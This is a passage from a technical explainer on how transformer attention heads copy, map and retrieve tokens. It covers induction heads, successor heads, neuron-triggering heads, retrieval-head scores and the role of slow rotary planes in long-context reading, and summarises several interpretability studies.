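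$$s = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\left(e_A^\top W_{QK}\, e_H \;+\; e_A^\top W_{QK} W_{OV}^{(1)}\, e_A\right)$$

The first term compares "Alex" with "Hart", as a one-layer model would. The second compares the current token with the token before "Hart". For an induction head, the matrix $W_{QK} W_{OV}^{(1)}$ has to give a high value when the two tokens are the same and a low value when they differ. The head then works for any pair of names, including pairs that never occurred in training.

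An earlier head can also change the query (query composition) or the content that a later head copies (value composition). To measure key composition, Elhage and colleagues compare the size of the combined matrix with the sizes of its two factors:

$$\frac{\left\|W_{QK}\,W_{OV}^{(1)}\right\|_F}{\left\|W_{QK}\right\|_F\,\left\|W_{OV}^{(1)}\right\|_F}$$

The norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ratio is high if the second head computes its keys from the directions that the first head writes to. Random matrices of the same shape provide a baseline. In a two-layer model without MLP blocks, Elhage and colleagues reported significant composition only between the keys of several second-layer heads and a single first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token. They later added a corrected figure because a software bug had affected the original.

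Two other tests support the account more directly. In the first, the model read the same sequence of random tokens three times in a row. Statistics about which words usually go together can't help predict random tokens, but the second-layer heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one earlier. When the current token had not occurred before, these heads attended to the first token in the input, which served as a sink.

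The second test examined the matrices. If an OV circuit copies, it should have mostly positive eigenvalues when expressed as a map from tokens to logits, because a positive eigenvalue corresponds to a weighted set of tokens that raise their own logits. The matching matrix in the QK circuit should also have mostly positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads scored near the maximum on both measures. Elhage and colleagues had picked these heads for their strong key composition, which doesn't imply positive eigenvalues, so the test isn't circular. It isn't conclusive for a single head, though, since a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the logits of some of its input tokens.

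Query composition could replace key composition in models that add position vectors to the stream. A first-layer head at the second "Alex" could find the first "Alex" and copy its position, and a later head could then attend one position further on. This wouldn't need a mark at "Hart". Elhage and colleagues mention this kind of algorithm but describe the version with shifted keys as the central trick.

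The previous-token head is also a simplification. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weight matrices of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into many simple parts, trained so that only a few are necessary on any input, even if an adversary chooses which of the others to remove. Most parts in the attention layers spanned several heads, including those that move information from the previous token. In a model like this, several heads may each contribute a different portion of the mark "after Alex".

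### Scoring induction heads

Matrices are hard to analyse in large models, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that came after an earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

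The prefix-matching score is the average attention weight on the right position. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a simple formula for a sequence of $N$ tokens that appears twice:

$$\text{score} = \frac{A_{N+1,\,2} + A_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + A_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}$$

In "A B C D E A B C D E", $N$ is 5 and the second "A" is at position 6. The formula takes the attention weight from that "A" to position 2, the first "B". A head that always attends to the right position scores 1. Olsson and colleagues use 25 random tokens, repeat them four times and put a start token in front. Without the start token, some heads that match prefixes in ordinary text score unusually low.

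The copying score uses a sample of 25 different random tokens. It takes the head's direct contribution to the logits, subtracts the mean and discards negative values. It then compares the increase for the attended token with the total increase for all tokens in the sample. The score ranges from −1, if the head raises only the logits of other tokens, to 1, if it raises only the logit of the attended token.

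High prefix-matching scores are common. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that the best head in each of eight small open models scored between 0.869 and 0.978, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. But a head with a high score may not copy the token it finds. According to *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), two of the ten highest-scoring heads in an ordinary model lowered the logit of the matched token, as did six of the ten in a variant trained differently. Such a head finds "Hart" as an induction head would, but lowers the probability that the model predicts it.

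*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues for using the prefix-matching score alone, because nearly all heads copy to some extent and the copying score doesn't single out induction heads. That is a good reason not to search for them by copying score, but the score is still needed to exclude heads that suppress the matched token.

Neither score measures how much a head contributes to ordinary predictions. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) makes this point about prefix matching. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) found that, on prose, the positions an induction head would pick out receive less than 2% of all attention.

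### Mapping "Monday" to "Tuesday"

A copying head can't predict a token that is absent from the context. In *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small*, Gould, Ho and colleagues studied prompts such as "If today is Monday, tomorrow is", where the answer is related to an earlier token but differs from it. They passed each head's output directly through the unembedding to see which tokens it promoted. Of the model's 144 heads, only head 9.1 (layer 9, head 1, both counted from zero) ranked the right day above the other six for every day of the week.

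Another head, 10.3, copied the day in the prompt. Its output alone gave that day an average probability of 0.59. Replacing this head's output with an average from other prompts lowered the probability of the right answer more than the same change to any other head. Gould and colleagues suggest that copying "Monday" helps to predict "Tuesday" because it raises days of the week above irrelevant words such as "tomorrow". The MLP block in layer 9 offsets the copying by lowering the logit of the day in the prompt.

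Gould and colleagues then tested these components without the rest of the model. They kept the two heads, the first MLP block and the layer 9 MLP block, and fixed both heads' attention on the day. This small circuit got all seven days right. It also got every month right, except that it followed "July" with "Aug" instead of "August", even though they had not used months to find it. For numbers, they used a simpler version built around head 9.1. It gave the right successor for 83 of the numbers from 1 to 100, while the complete model did badly on the same task.

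The researchers fixed the attention by hand, so this experiment shows what the heads do with a day once they attend to it, but not how they find it. In the intact model, head 9.1 gave the day an average weight of only 0.21 and put most of the rest on the start token. Forcing all of the head's attention onto the day improved the intact model's predictions.

The word "tomorrow" helps direct the head's attention. Gould and colleagues added five times the unembedding vector of "tomorrow" to the residual stream after layer 8, and the head's attention weight on the day rose from 0.21 to 0.59. Subtracting the same amount lowered it to 0.03. "Tomorrow" therefore affects the prediction partly through the QK circuit, while the OV circuit turns "Monday" into "Tuesday".

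### Successor heads in other models

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, turned this behaviour into a general definition. They collected tokens from eight ordered sequences, including numbers, days, months and letters. For each token $t$, they embed it, apply the first MLP block, then the head's OV matrix, then the unembedding $W_U$:

$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E\, t)$$

The head passes if the successor of $t$ gets a higher logit than every other token in the same sequence. A successor head passes for more than half of the tokens. Gould, Ong and colleagues found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. The test doesn't use attention weights, so it identifies heads by what they do with a token, not by where they attend.

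The head doesn't have to store every pair separately. In Pythia-1.4B, the vectors that enter the head contain features for a token's place in its sequence, counted modulo 10. The vectors for "2", "32", "172", "February" and "second" all contain the same feature. To check this, the researchers trained a linear classifier on numerals alone to identify the place modulo 10. It was right for 94 of 102 tokens from the other sequences.

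They also edited the features. Subtracting the feature for 5 from "fifth" and adding the one for 7 made the head promote "eighth", the successor of "seventh". When the new digit was higher than the old one, these edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and 53% for months. The edits mostly failed when the new digit was lower, because the head favours larger values, and they did not work for days or letters. The features therefore explain only part of the mapping.

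One head can perform several mappings on ordinary text. Gould, Ong and colleagues tested a "successor head" on 128 passages by replacing its direct contribution to the logits with its average contribution. Predicting successors was the head's most common function and accounted for 38% of its reduction in loss. The head also completed acronyms, for example by raising the logit for "AP" after "access points (".

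Selecting heads by attention pattern gives weaker results. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested three models with about a billion active parameters on sequences of days, months and numbers. Xu removed the five heads in each model that most strongly showed the expected attention pattern, then compared the damage with the effect of removing random heads from the same layers.

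| Model | Fall in accuracy, chosen heads (percentage points) | Average fall, random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 38 | 21 |
| OLMo 1B | 81 | 58 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 2 | 21 |

In Pythia, the effect of removing random heads varied so much that the difference between them and the chosen heads is not convincing. In OLMoE, removing the chosen heads did almost nothing, while removing the previous-token heads had the largest effect of any group Xu tried. These results show that a plausible attention pattern is a poor way to find the heads that perform a mapping. They don't contradict the definition of successor heads, which rests on the OV circuit.

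### Triggering a neuron

After "Ripe apples hung from the branch, and she picked", the next token may be "an". That word doesn't appear in the text, and it isn't tied to one earlier token the way "Tuesday" is tied to "Monday". A head could instead detect that a word beginning with a vowel is likely to come soon and activate a neuron that raises the probability of "an". Miller and Neo found a neuron for "an" in GPT-2.

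A neuron with input weights $w_{\text{in}}$, output weights $w_{\text{out}}$ and nonlinear function $\sigma$ has an activation $a$ and changes the stream $x$ as follows:

$$a = \sigma(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + a\,w_{\text{out}}$$

Suppose that $\sigma$ turns negative numbers into zero, a head contributes 2 to $w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$, and everything else contributes −1. The activation is then 1, but without the head it would be 0 and the neuron would add nothing. If everything else contributed −3, the activation would be 0 with or without the head. The effect of a triggering head therefore depends on what other components have written to the stream. A copying head adds the same amount to a logit whatever they have written, as long as its attention and the model's rescaling of the stream stay the same.

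In *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024) searched for such pairs of heads and neurons. They call a neuron a next-token neuron if its output weights have a large dot product with the embedding of some token. In GPT-2 Large, they chose the 40 neurons with the largest such dot products in each of the last five layers and collected the 20 texts that activated each neuron most strongly. For each text, they took the dot product of every head's output with the neuron's input weights. They counted a head as active on a text if this dot product was more than two standard deviations above the average.

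Different heads activated the same neuron in different contexts. One head activated the neuron for "as" in "as early as" and "as high as", but not in "such as" or "so long as". For "number", one head responded to rankings such as "peaked at number one" and another to phrases such as "mobile number".

To test whether these patterns held beyond the examples, Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 write a description of when each head was active, then use only that description to predict the head's activity on ten new texts. The average score for GPT-2 Large was 0.575, compared with 0.558 for random neurons in the same layers and about 0.5 for guessing. The difference between heads and random neurons is statistically significant but very small, so the clear examples probably aren't typical. The scores also depend on how well GPT-4 can describe a pattern. It failed to describe one group of heads that were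 active when a phrase was about to repeat, as in "How many minutes are there", although a human reader could see the pattern.

These heads also show that copying and triggering can overlap. A head may find a repeated phrase as an induction head does, but raise the next token's logit through a neuron. The copying score would not capture this, because it measures only the head's direct effect on the logits.

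Neo and colleagues also switched off individual heads. The probability of the neuron's token fell more on texts where the head was active than on texts where it was inactive, in all three sizes of GPT-2 they tested. This is evidence that the heads help produce the prediction, but the falls were small compared with the original probabilities, perhaps because other heads had similar effects. The experiment doesn't show how much of the fall came through the neuron, since switching off a head removes all its effects.

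### When a token has had two different successors

The basic induction circuit can't choose between two tokens that each followed an earlier copy of the current token. In "She flew from San Antonio to San Francisco, then again from San", both "Antonio" and "Francisco" are marked as following "San". If each has an attention score of 6 and the other eleven tokens score 0, each city gets a weight of 0.49, so the head raises the predictions for both equally.

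Olsson and colleagues' definition allows a head to match "current and/or recent tokens", but their test uses random tokens that normally have only one successor each, so a head that matches one token and a head that matches three can both get a perfect score.

To resolve the San Antonio case, a head could also compare the tokens before "San". If a match on "from" adds 3 to the score, "Antonio" scores 9 and "Francisco" still scores 6, so the weights become 0.95 and 0.05. For this to work, the key at "Antonio" must contain the token two positions back, and the query at the last "San" must contain the token one position back.

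Heads that each attend one token back can together supply both "San" and "from" at "Antonio". A head in an early layer copies "from" into the stream at "San". A head in a later layer then reads the stream at "San" and can copy both tokens to "Antonio". Each additional layer with such a head can extend the reach by one token. Elhage and colleagues suggested that this might explain why they often saw heads that attend one token back but not heads that attend two back. Such chains had little effect on the loss in their two-layer model, but they expected the chains to matter more in deeper models.

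Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, tested this idea on artificial sequences. They arranged eight random tokens in four different orders, repeated each order eight times, and shuffled the resulting chunks. Every token thus had several possible successors, and the right one depended on the chunk. In a harder version, they arranged shorter chunks into larger repeated units, so predicting the start of the next chunk required even more context.

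Three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, learned to predict both kinds of sequence from the context alone. Saanum and colleagues identified induction heads with the usual test on random tokens, then measured how often each one attended to a successor from the right kind of chunk. Some of these induction heads, in later layers, did so more often as the sequence went on, while others, in earlier layers, kept spreading their attention over successors from all chunks.

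To find out where the later heads got their information, the researchers trained linear classifiers on the output of every head to tell whether the current chunk was of the same kind as the one before. Accuracy was above 90% for several heads. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, these included head 13-4, which always attended to the previous token, and head 14-8, which attended to several preceding tokens.

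A classifier can show that a head's output contains information, but not that the model uses it. Saanum and colleagues therefore switched off head 13-4 and looked at the effect on 14-3, an induction head in the next layer. If head 13-4 carried only the identity of the previous token, head 14-3 should have lost its ability to find successors. Instead, it still attended mostly to successors, but almost stopped favoring those from the right chunk. Other heads must have supplied the previous token's identity, while head 13-4 passed on information from further back, even though its attention map looks the same as that of a simple previous-token head.

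The result also held for groups of heads. Switching off all heads whose classifier accuracy was above 85% made the models' predictions much worse and sharply reduced the induction heads' ability to choose the right chunk. Switching off the same number of random heads had a much smaller effect. Saanum and colleagues reproduced the main findings in four other models from the Gemma, Llama, SmolLM and Qwen3 families.

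The natural-language test used 16 sentences with two possible successors, each in two versions with the order reversed. One text mentions San Antonio with the Alamo and San Francisco with the Golden Gate Bridge, then ends with the writer saying that after seeing the Alamo, they realized how much they liked "San". Head 19-3, which had done well on the artificial sequences, attended more to "Antonio". Head 2-3, which had not done well on them, attended about equally to both cities.

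Chains of one-step-back heads can't fully explain this result. The tokens just before the last "San" are "how much I liked", which match neither earlier occurrence. The useful clue is "Alamo", which appears further back and follows "Antonio" in the first sentence. Another text asks for the Apple product that someone wears on the wrist, so the model has to relate "wrist" to "Watch" rather than match a repeated sequence. Saanum and colleagues ran their test of head 13-4 only on the artificial sequences. For the sentences, they showed that some induction heads attend to the right successor, but not which earlier heads make this possible.

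## Which heads read from far back

Most experiments on copying and mapping use short prompts, so they don't show which heads read text hundreds or thousands of tokens back. To find such heads, some researchers have recorded where every head in a model attends. Others have looked for the heads a model needs to find a fact in a long document. The heads they found work largely by matching words, which limits what a model can find far back in the text.

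### A census of 1,024 heads

In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin ran Mistral-7B on 100 windows of 2,048 tokens from four novels and sorted the attention of all 1,024 heads by the position of the token that received it.

Sinks, where heads put weight they have no other use for, took 60% of all attention. Oskin counted as sinks the start token, the first 64 positions, newlines, and any other token with more than 5% of a window's attention. The sinks' share was 84% in layer 2 but below 40% in layers 0 and 13. The rest of the attention divides up as follows:

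| Where the non-sink attention goes | Share |
|---|---|
| The reading position itself | 7.2% |
| The previous token | 8.1% |
| 2–8 tokens back | 18.1% |
| 9–16 tokens back | 6.4% |
| 17–64 tokens back | 12.7% |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% |
| Articles, commas and similar tokens 65 or more back | 17.3% |
| Induction targets (the token after the last occurrence of the current token, or of a similar internal state) | 3.4% |
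| An earlier occurrence of the current token, or the token before it | 2.5% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, matching quotation marks and other structure | 5.8% |

Excluding attention to sinks, just over half of attention goes to tokens within 64 tokens. Distant content words get 18.4%, or about 7% of all attention when sinks are included.

Few heads specialise. For the median head, the largest category holds only 23% of its non-sink attention. Distant content is the largest category for 490 heads, the previous token for 214, and tokens 17–64 back for 208. But 490 overstates how many heads specialise in distant reading, because the distant category covers far more positions than the others. At position 1,500, well over a thousand tokens are at least 65 back, so even a head that spread its attention evenly would be classed as distant. When Oskin merged the categories into broader groups, 191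 heads read almost only nearby text and 674 mixed nearby and distant reading.

### Which attention forecasts the next token

Oskin tested which attention helps prediction by turning it into simple rules. For each of the largest categories, the rule uses the 16 heads that put the most attention there. It finds the current token in the text these heads attend to and predicts the token that followed it. Oskin added each rule to a basic forecaster that uses no attention and measured how much more often the forecaster then matched Mistral's top prediction. He chose the heads using one half of the novels and tested the rules on the other half, then swapped the halves.

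| How the rule chooses what to copy | Gain in agreement (percentage points, two halves) |
|---|---|
| 16 heads that read distant content | 1.56 / 1.60 |
| Four text-only rules | 0.83 to 0.96 |
| All 1,024 heads together | 0.77 / 0.38 |
| The latest occurrence of the current token | 0.59 / 0.74 |
| A random occurrence | 0.30 / 0.49 |
| 16 heads that read 17–64 tokens back | 0.29 / 0.27 |
| 16 heads that read distant articles, commas and similar tokens | 0.14 / 0.06 |
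| 16 heads that read the current token, the previous token, or 9–16 back | at most 0.08 |

The 16 heads that read distant content were the only ones to beat every rule that doesn't use attention. One of these text-only rules copies from the occurrence preceded by the longest matching run of tokens. The text-only rules recovered 53–60% of the heads' gain, but adding the heads to the best rule gained another 0.9 points. So the heads also use something other than matching tokens to choose occurrences.

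Oskin looked at the cases where the heads were right and the longest-match rule was wrong. In about 80% of them, the occurrence that the heads read from had no preceding token in common with the current text. That occurrence usually came from the same scene or concerned the same person. At "said the", for example, the heads read from "said my convict to the sergeant", hundreds of tokens earlier. However, low overlap is expected when the longest-match rule fails, and Oskin did not measure how often the other occurrences also had no overlap.

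Of the 16 heads, 13 were the same in both halves of the novels, and all 13 are in layers 15 to 22. They also respond to longer matches. Averaged over all heads, a token that followed an earlier copy of the current token got 1.7 times as much attention as other tokens at the same distance. When the last two tokens matched, it got 3.8 times as much. For one of the 13 heads, these ratios were 21 and 176. A head with this preference could distinguish "San Antonio" from "San Francisco" when the token before "San" differs.

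Heads score on this test only by copying. A previous-token head that marks "Hart" as following "Alex" would score nothing, even though an induction head depends on that mark. Oskin also didn't switch off any heads, so the results show that the attention of these 16 heads predicts the model's output, but not that the model needs them.

### The retrieval score

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, had already switched off heads that read from far back. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a short fact (the needle) in a long, unrelated text and asks the model for it. A head gets credit for a token if, while the model is writing that token, the head's largest attention weight is on the same token in the needle. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ the set of tokens for which head $h$ gets credit, its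 retrieval score is

$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that gets credit for 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged each head's scores over about 600 tests per model, in texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called every head with an average above 0.1 a retrieval head. In the Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral models they tested, 3–6% of heads passed this threshold and 45–73% scored exactly 0.

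Switching off the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's needle score below 50 out of 100. Switching off randomly chosen other heads lowered scores much less. In one test, the needle was a sentence recommending eating a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco. Without its retrieval heads, the model produced a fluent but unrelated sentence recommending going to the beach.

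Outside this test, switching off the heads lowered a Mistral model's F1 score on questions about recent news articles by as much as 23%. It also made answers to reasoning problems worse when the model wrote out its steps, but hardly affected answers the model gave directly. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model has to refer back to the question when it writes out its reasoning, while direct answers come mostly from knowledge stored in the MLP blocks.

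The retrieval score doesn't measure what the OV circuit copies, so the evidence that these heads supply the answer comes from switching them off. An induction head could also score highly. Once the model has written "eat", an induction head attends to the token after "eat" in the needle, which is the token the model is about to write. It could score 0.9 on a 10-token needle by missing only the first token, even though that is the token for which the model has to find the needle from the question.

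### Heads that match the question to the text

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, therefore measure attention from the question instead of from the answer. Write $q$ for the positions of the question and $D^*$ for the positions of the relevant text. The score is the average attention that a question token gives to the relevant text:

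$$\text{QRscore}_h = \frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{i \in q}\; \sum_{j \in D^*} A_{ij}$$

The head can also get credit for finding a passage that the model will paraphrase, because it doesn't have to attend to the exact token that the model writes next. Zhang and colleagues used 70 questions about long chat histories to choose heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of their top 32 heads were also in the top 32 by the original retrieval score, although chance would give an overlap of 1. Switching off the new set made the model fail the needle test almost completely. Switching off the original set had a much smaller effect, even though those heads had been selected on that test.

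An experiment by Oskin helps explain the difference. Each document contained four seven-digit codes, each with its own label, and the question asked for one code by its label. Oskin made the passage containing that code visible to Mistral-7B only from a chosen point in the question onwards. The model gave the right code in 75 of 81 cases when the passage became visible one position before the label, and in none when it became visible one position after. At least when a document contains several similar passages, the model has to find the right one while it processes the word in the question that identifies it, before it writes any of the answer.

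Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HeadMem*, showed that some heads can find the answer even when the model reads the document and the question separately. They computed keys from the document and queries from the question, without rotary encoding, and chose the 16 heads whose queries best matched the keys of the answers. In ordinary use on texts of 32,000 tokens, switching off these 16 heads lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B from 82.5 to 54.4, while switching off random heads from the same layers gave a median score of 79.3. With 64 heads switched off, the score fell to 7.1, but switching off as many random heads also did serious harm, with a median score of 48.2.

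### Retrieval heads in other models

Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, searched for retrieval heads in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The needle was a random five-character code. Bayram counted a head as a retrieval head if its largest attention weight at the start of the answer fell on the needle in more than 10% of tests. Between 4% and 9% of heads qualified. Switching them off lowered accuracy from 100% to 0% in OLMo-2, but only to 58% in Qwen2.5. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads had no effect in either model.

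The four models also differ in their rotary base, which developers raise to make the slow pairs of the rotary encoding turn even more slowly. Models with a high base did not have fewer retrieval heads. Llama 2, with a base of 10,000, had 42, and Llama 3.1, with a base of 500,000, had 47. The models also differ in training data and design, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the base.

Which heads qualify depends heavily on the test. When Bayram compared this method with one closer to the original retrieval score, the two sets of heads for Qwen2.5 overlapped by only 22%. Models also differ. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) found that high retrieval scores were concentrated in a few heads in Llama-3.1-8B but more spread out in Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B. They trained each model to prefer its normal answers to the answers it gave with its retrieval heads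 switched off. On a set of long-document tasks at 128,000 tokens, this raised Llama's score from 46.4 to 48.7 but Qwen's only from 44.7 to 45.6. They think Qwen's remaining heads compensated for the missing ones, leaving the two sets of answers too similar for the model to learn much from.

A model seems to use at least some of the same heads on short and long texts. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) selected 58 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads text and images, by testing it on inputs of 8,000 tokens. Switching these heads off lowered text retrieval to 9.1% on inputs of more than 100,000 tokens. Heads selected using inputs of 128,000 tokens were just as necessary on short inputs.

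The number of retrieval heads may also depend little on how many heads a model has. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) compared models that differed only in whether they had many narrow heads or fewer wide ones. The models with wide heads had about as many retrieval heads as the others and retrieved better from long texts.

### Finding long-range heads from the weights

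Yang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomy-of-Heads*, identify heads that read from far back without running the model on any text. They use the matrix of the QK circuit, which determines where a head attends. Its singular values $\sigma_k$ measure the strength of the separate directions along which the head can match a query with a key. The effective rank measures how many of these directions matter:

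$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Four equally strong directions give an effective rank of 4. If one direction has 97% of the total strength and the other three have 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2. In Qwen2.5-7B, heads with a low effective rank tended to attend further back. Yang and colleagues suggest that a head dominated by a few directions searches the whole text for particular content.

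They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B by hiding a passkey in texts of 32,000 tokens and restricting more and more heads to the first 128 and last 256 tokens. Accuracy collapsed quickly when they started with the heads of lowest effective rank, hardly changed when they started with the highest, and was in between when the order was random. The measure therefore separates local from long-range heads at least roughly. But their method keeps half of the heads at full range, so it doesn't isolate the few percent found with the needle tests.

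Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Full Attention Strikes Back*, kept only 15% of heads at full range in a Qwen3 model and limited the others to the last 8,192 tokens and a few sink tokens. After about 600 steps of further training, the model had lost little accuracy on long texts. They also found that the same type of head can read very different amounts of text. In a needle test, two tokens received 96.6% of the attention, but when the current token was "Galápagos" in a long passage, 90% of the attention was spread over about 8,000 tokens.

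### Induction, copy and retrieval heads

The same head can be called a copy head, an induction head, and a retrieval head, because the names describe different properties. "Copy head" usually means a head whose OV circuit raises the logit of the attended token. An induction head also does this, and it finds that token by matching the current token with an earlier one. A retrieval head brings a needed token from far back, whatever kind of match it uses.

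In Llama-3.1-8B, many of the heads that read from far back behave like induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Ma and colleagues tested the 16 heads they selected on repeated random tokens and found an average induction score of 0.195, compared with 0.023 for the other heads. When a token in the question also occurred in the document, the 16 heads put 9% of that token's attention on the tokens right after its matches, compared with 0.4% for the other heads. Mistral showed the same pattern more weakly. But in Qwen2.5, the selected heads attended to the matching token itself.

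Oskin calls the 16 heads from the census copy heads because they read from earlier occurrences of the current token. This group is also mixed. One head in layer 18 puts about half of its non-sink attention on tokens that follow a match, while another, in layer 15, puts 29% on the matching tokens. The layer 15 head can't copy what came next, because a token's stream holds nothing about the tokens after it. It could still bring information about the scene or help a later head find the right place.

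If a head matches only tokens, it should fail when a question and the relevant fact use different words. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) found that models also have heads that copy meaning. Token induction heads copy text word for word, while concept induction heads attend to the ends of words that span several tokens and help with tasks such as translating a word. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the token induction heads, the models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly. Models can therefore carry meaning from earlier text without copying its words, but this doesn't show that they can find a distant passage by its meaning.

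NoLiMa, a benchmark of facts hidden in long texts, tests this directly. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example where the text says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. Answering it requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on NoLiMa fell from 36.7% with 4,000 tokens of text to 17.2% with 32,000, and that Qwen3-4B's fell from 30.6% to 4.0%.

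Ma and colleagues used their 16 heads to select 2,048 tokens from each NoLiMa text and gave these to Llama-3.1-8B in place of the full text. On texts of 32,000 tokens, the model scored 17.9, about the same as with the full text (15.5), but it scored only 0.3 with tokens selected by BM25, a standard word-search method. These heads therefore respond to some links in meaning, although Ma and colleagues describe them as token-matching heads.

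Their description fits better when answering a question requires a chain of statements. In one task, the question contains a value, the first of five statements assigns that value to a variable, and each later statement passes it on to another variable. The heads never selected all five statements. When Ma and colleagues added the missing ones, Llama's score at 128,000 tokens rose from 35.8 to 98.8. So the model could combine the statements, but the heads could not find them all from the words of the question.

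### Asking by word and by description

Oskin compared the two kinds of match on the same facts. Each text contained a seven-digit code attached to a named thing, plus three other codes in the same format. One question used the thing's name, and another described it without sharing a content word with the passage. For instance, the model might have to match a question about a pet to a passage about a cat. The models had full attention over the text.

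| Distance and type of question | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description, 1,000 tokens back | 95% | 89% | 99% |
| Description, 3,000 back | 72% | 60% | 98% |
| Description, 5,000 back | 63% | 44% | 84% |
| Description, 10,000 back | not tested | 28% | 98% |
| Description, 20,000 back | not tested | 17% | 75% |
| Description, 32,000 (Mistral) or 128,000 (Llama) back | 7–11% | 9–16% | 0% |
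| Name, at the same far distance | 89% | 94% | 94% |

The ranges are for questions with and without a worked example. Guessing among the four codes would give 25%, so at the far distance the descriptions didn't help any of the models. With the name, each model found the code about nine times in ten. The larger Llama model could use descriptions over a much greater distance than the smaller one, but Oskin didn't test it between 20,000 and 128,000 tokens, so the distance at which its accuracy drops is unclear.

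When Oskin asked the models to name the described thing before giving the code, accuracy rose from 11% to 69% for Mistral and from 16% to 75% for the smaller Llama. The models often produced the right name even when the passage was out of reach, so they could work out the name from the description alone. Once the name was in the recent text, heads could match it with the distant passage.

### Slow and fast rotary planes

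The rotary encoding explains part of this. Oskin calls each pair of query or key entries that the encoding rotates a plane. Zhou and colleagues write the score of two tokens at distance $\Delta$ as a sum over these planes, leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d}$:

$$s = \sum_i \left[a_i \cos(\theta_i \Delta) + b_i \sin(\theta_i \Delta)\right]$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ depend on the content of the two tokens, and $\theta_i$ is the angle by which plane $i$ turns per token. In Mistral-7B, the fastest plane makes a full turn about every six tokens, so changing the distance by three tokens roughly negates its contribution. The slowest plane takes about five million tokens, so the same change hardly affects its contribution.

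A plane can match content reliably only if it turns by less than about 1 radian between the two tokens. Oskin calculated that 39 of Mistral's 64 planes meet this condition at a distance of 200 tokens, 26 at 3,000 and 15 at 32,000. A head that reads from far back therefore has to rely on the planes that turn slowly.

Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, found that retrieval heads make more use of the slow planes. Bayram tested this by zeroing query and key entries in OLMo-2's 30 strongest retrieval heads, using texts of 4,096 tokens. Zeroing the 32 slowest of the 128 entries lowered accuracy from 100% to 18%, while zeroing 32 random entries lowered it only to 98%. Zeroing the 16 slowest had no effect in other heads from the same layers. The slow planes also mattered in the other four models Bayram tested this way.

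*AdaRoPE* (2026) found a matching pattern in models trained on an artificial task. As the distance the model had to read back grew from 1 to 512 tokens, the main contributions to the attention scores shifted from fast planes to slower ones.

In documents of 8,000 tokens, Oskin kept only the 15 slowest planes for all keys more than 1,024 tokens back. The loss rose by just 0.03, and the model still found all 38 needles. With only the 15 fastest planes, the loss rose by 6.85 and the model found none. But keeping only the fast planes also destroyed the attention sink, so this result doesn't show how much they contribute to reading from far back.

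Small shifts in position barely affect the slow planes, so the exact position of a distant passage matters little. Oskin changed the stored positions of distant keys in 25 ways, including giving them all the same position, and Mistral still found the needle in all 7,500 tests. The order of words within a passage survives such changes because earlier heads, including previous-token heads that use the fast planes, have already recorded it in the passage's streams. This would explain why Barenholtz found that word order within distant sentences helps prediction, while the order of the sentences hardly matters.

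The planes may also explain why a head can find a distant passage by a name but not by a description. On the slow planes alone, an identical word can produce a high score, while a related word produces a lower one, and thousands of other tokens can together draw most of the attention weight away from a lower score. Suppose that a name scores 12, a description scores 8 and every other token scores 0. With 1,000 other tokens, the weight on the passage is 0.99 for the name and 0.75 for the description. With 32,000, the weights are 0.84 and 0.09.

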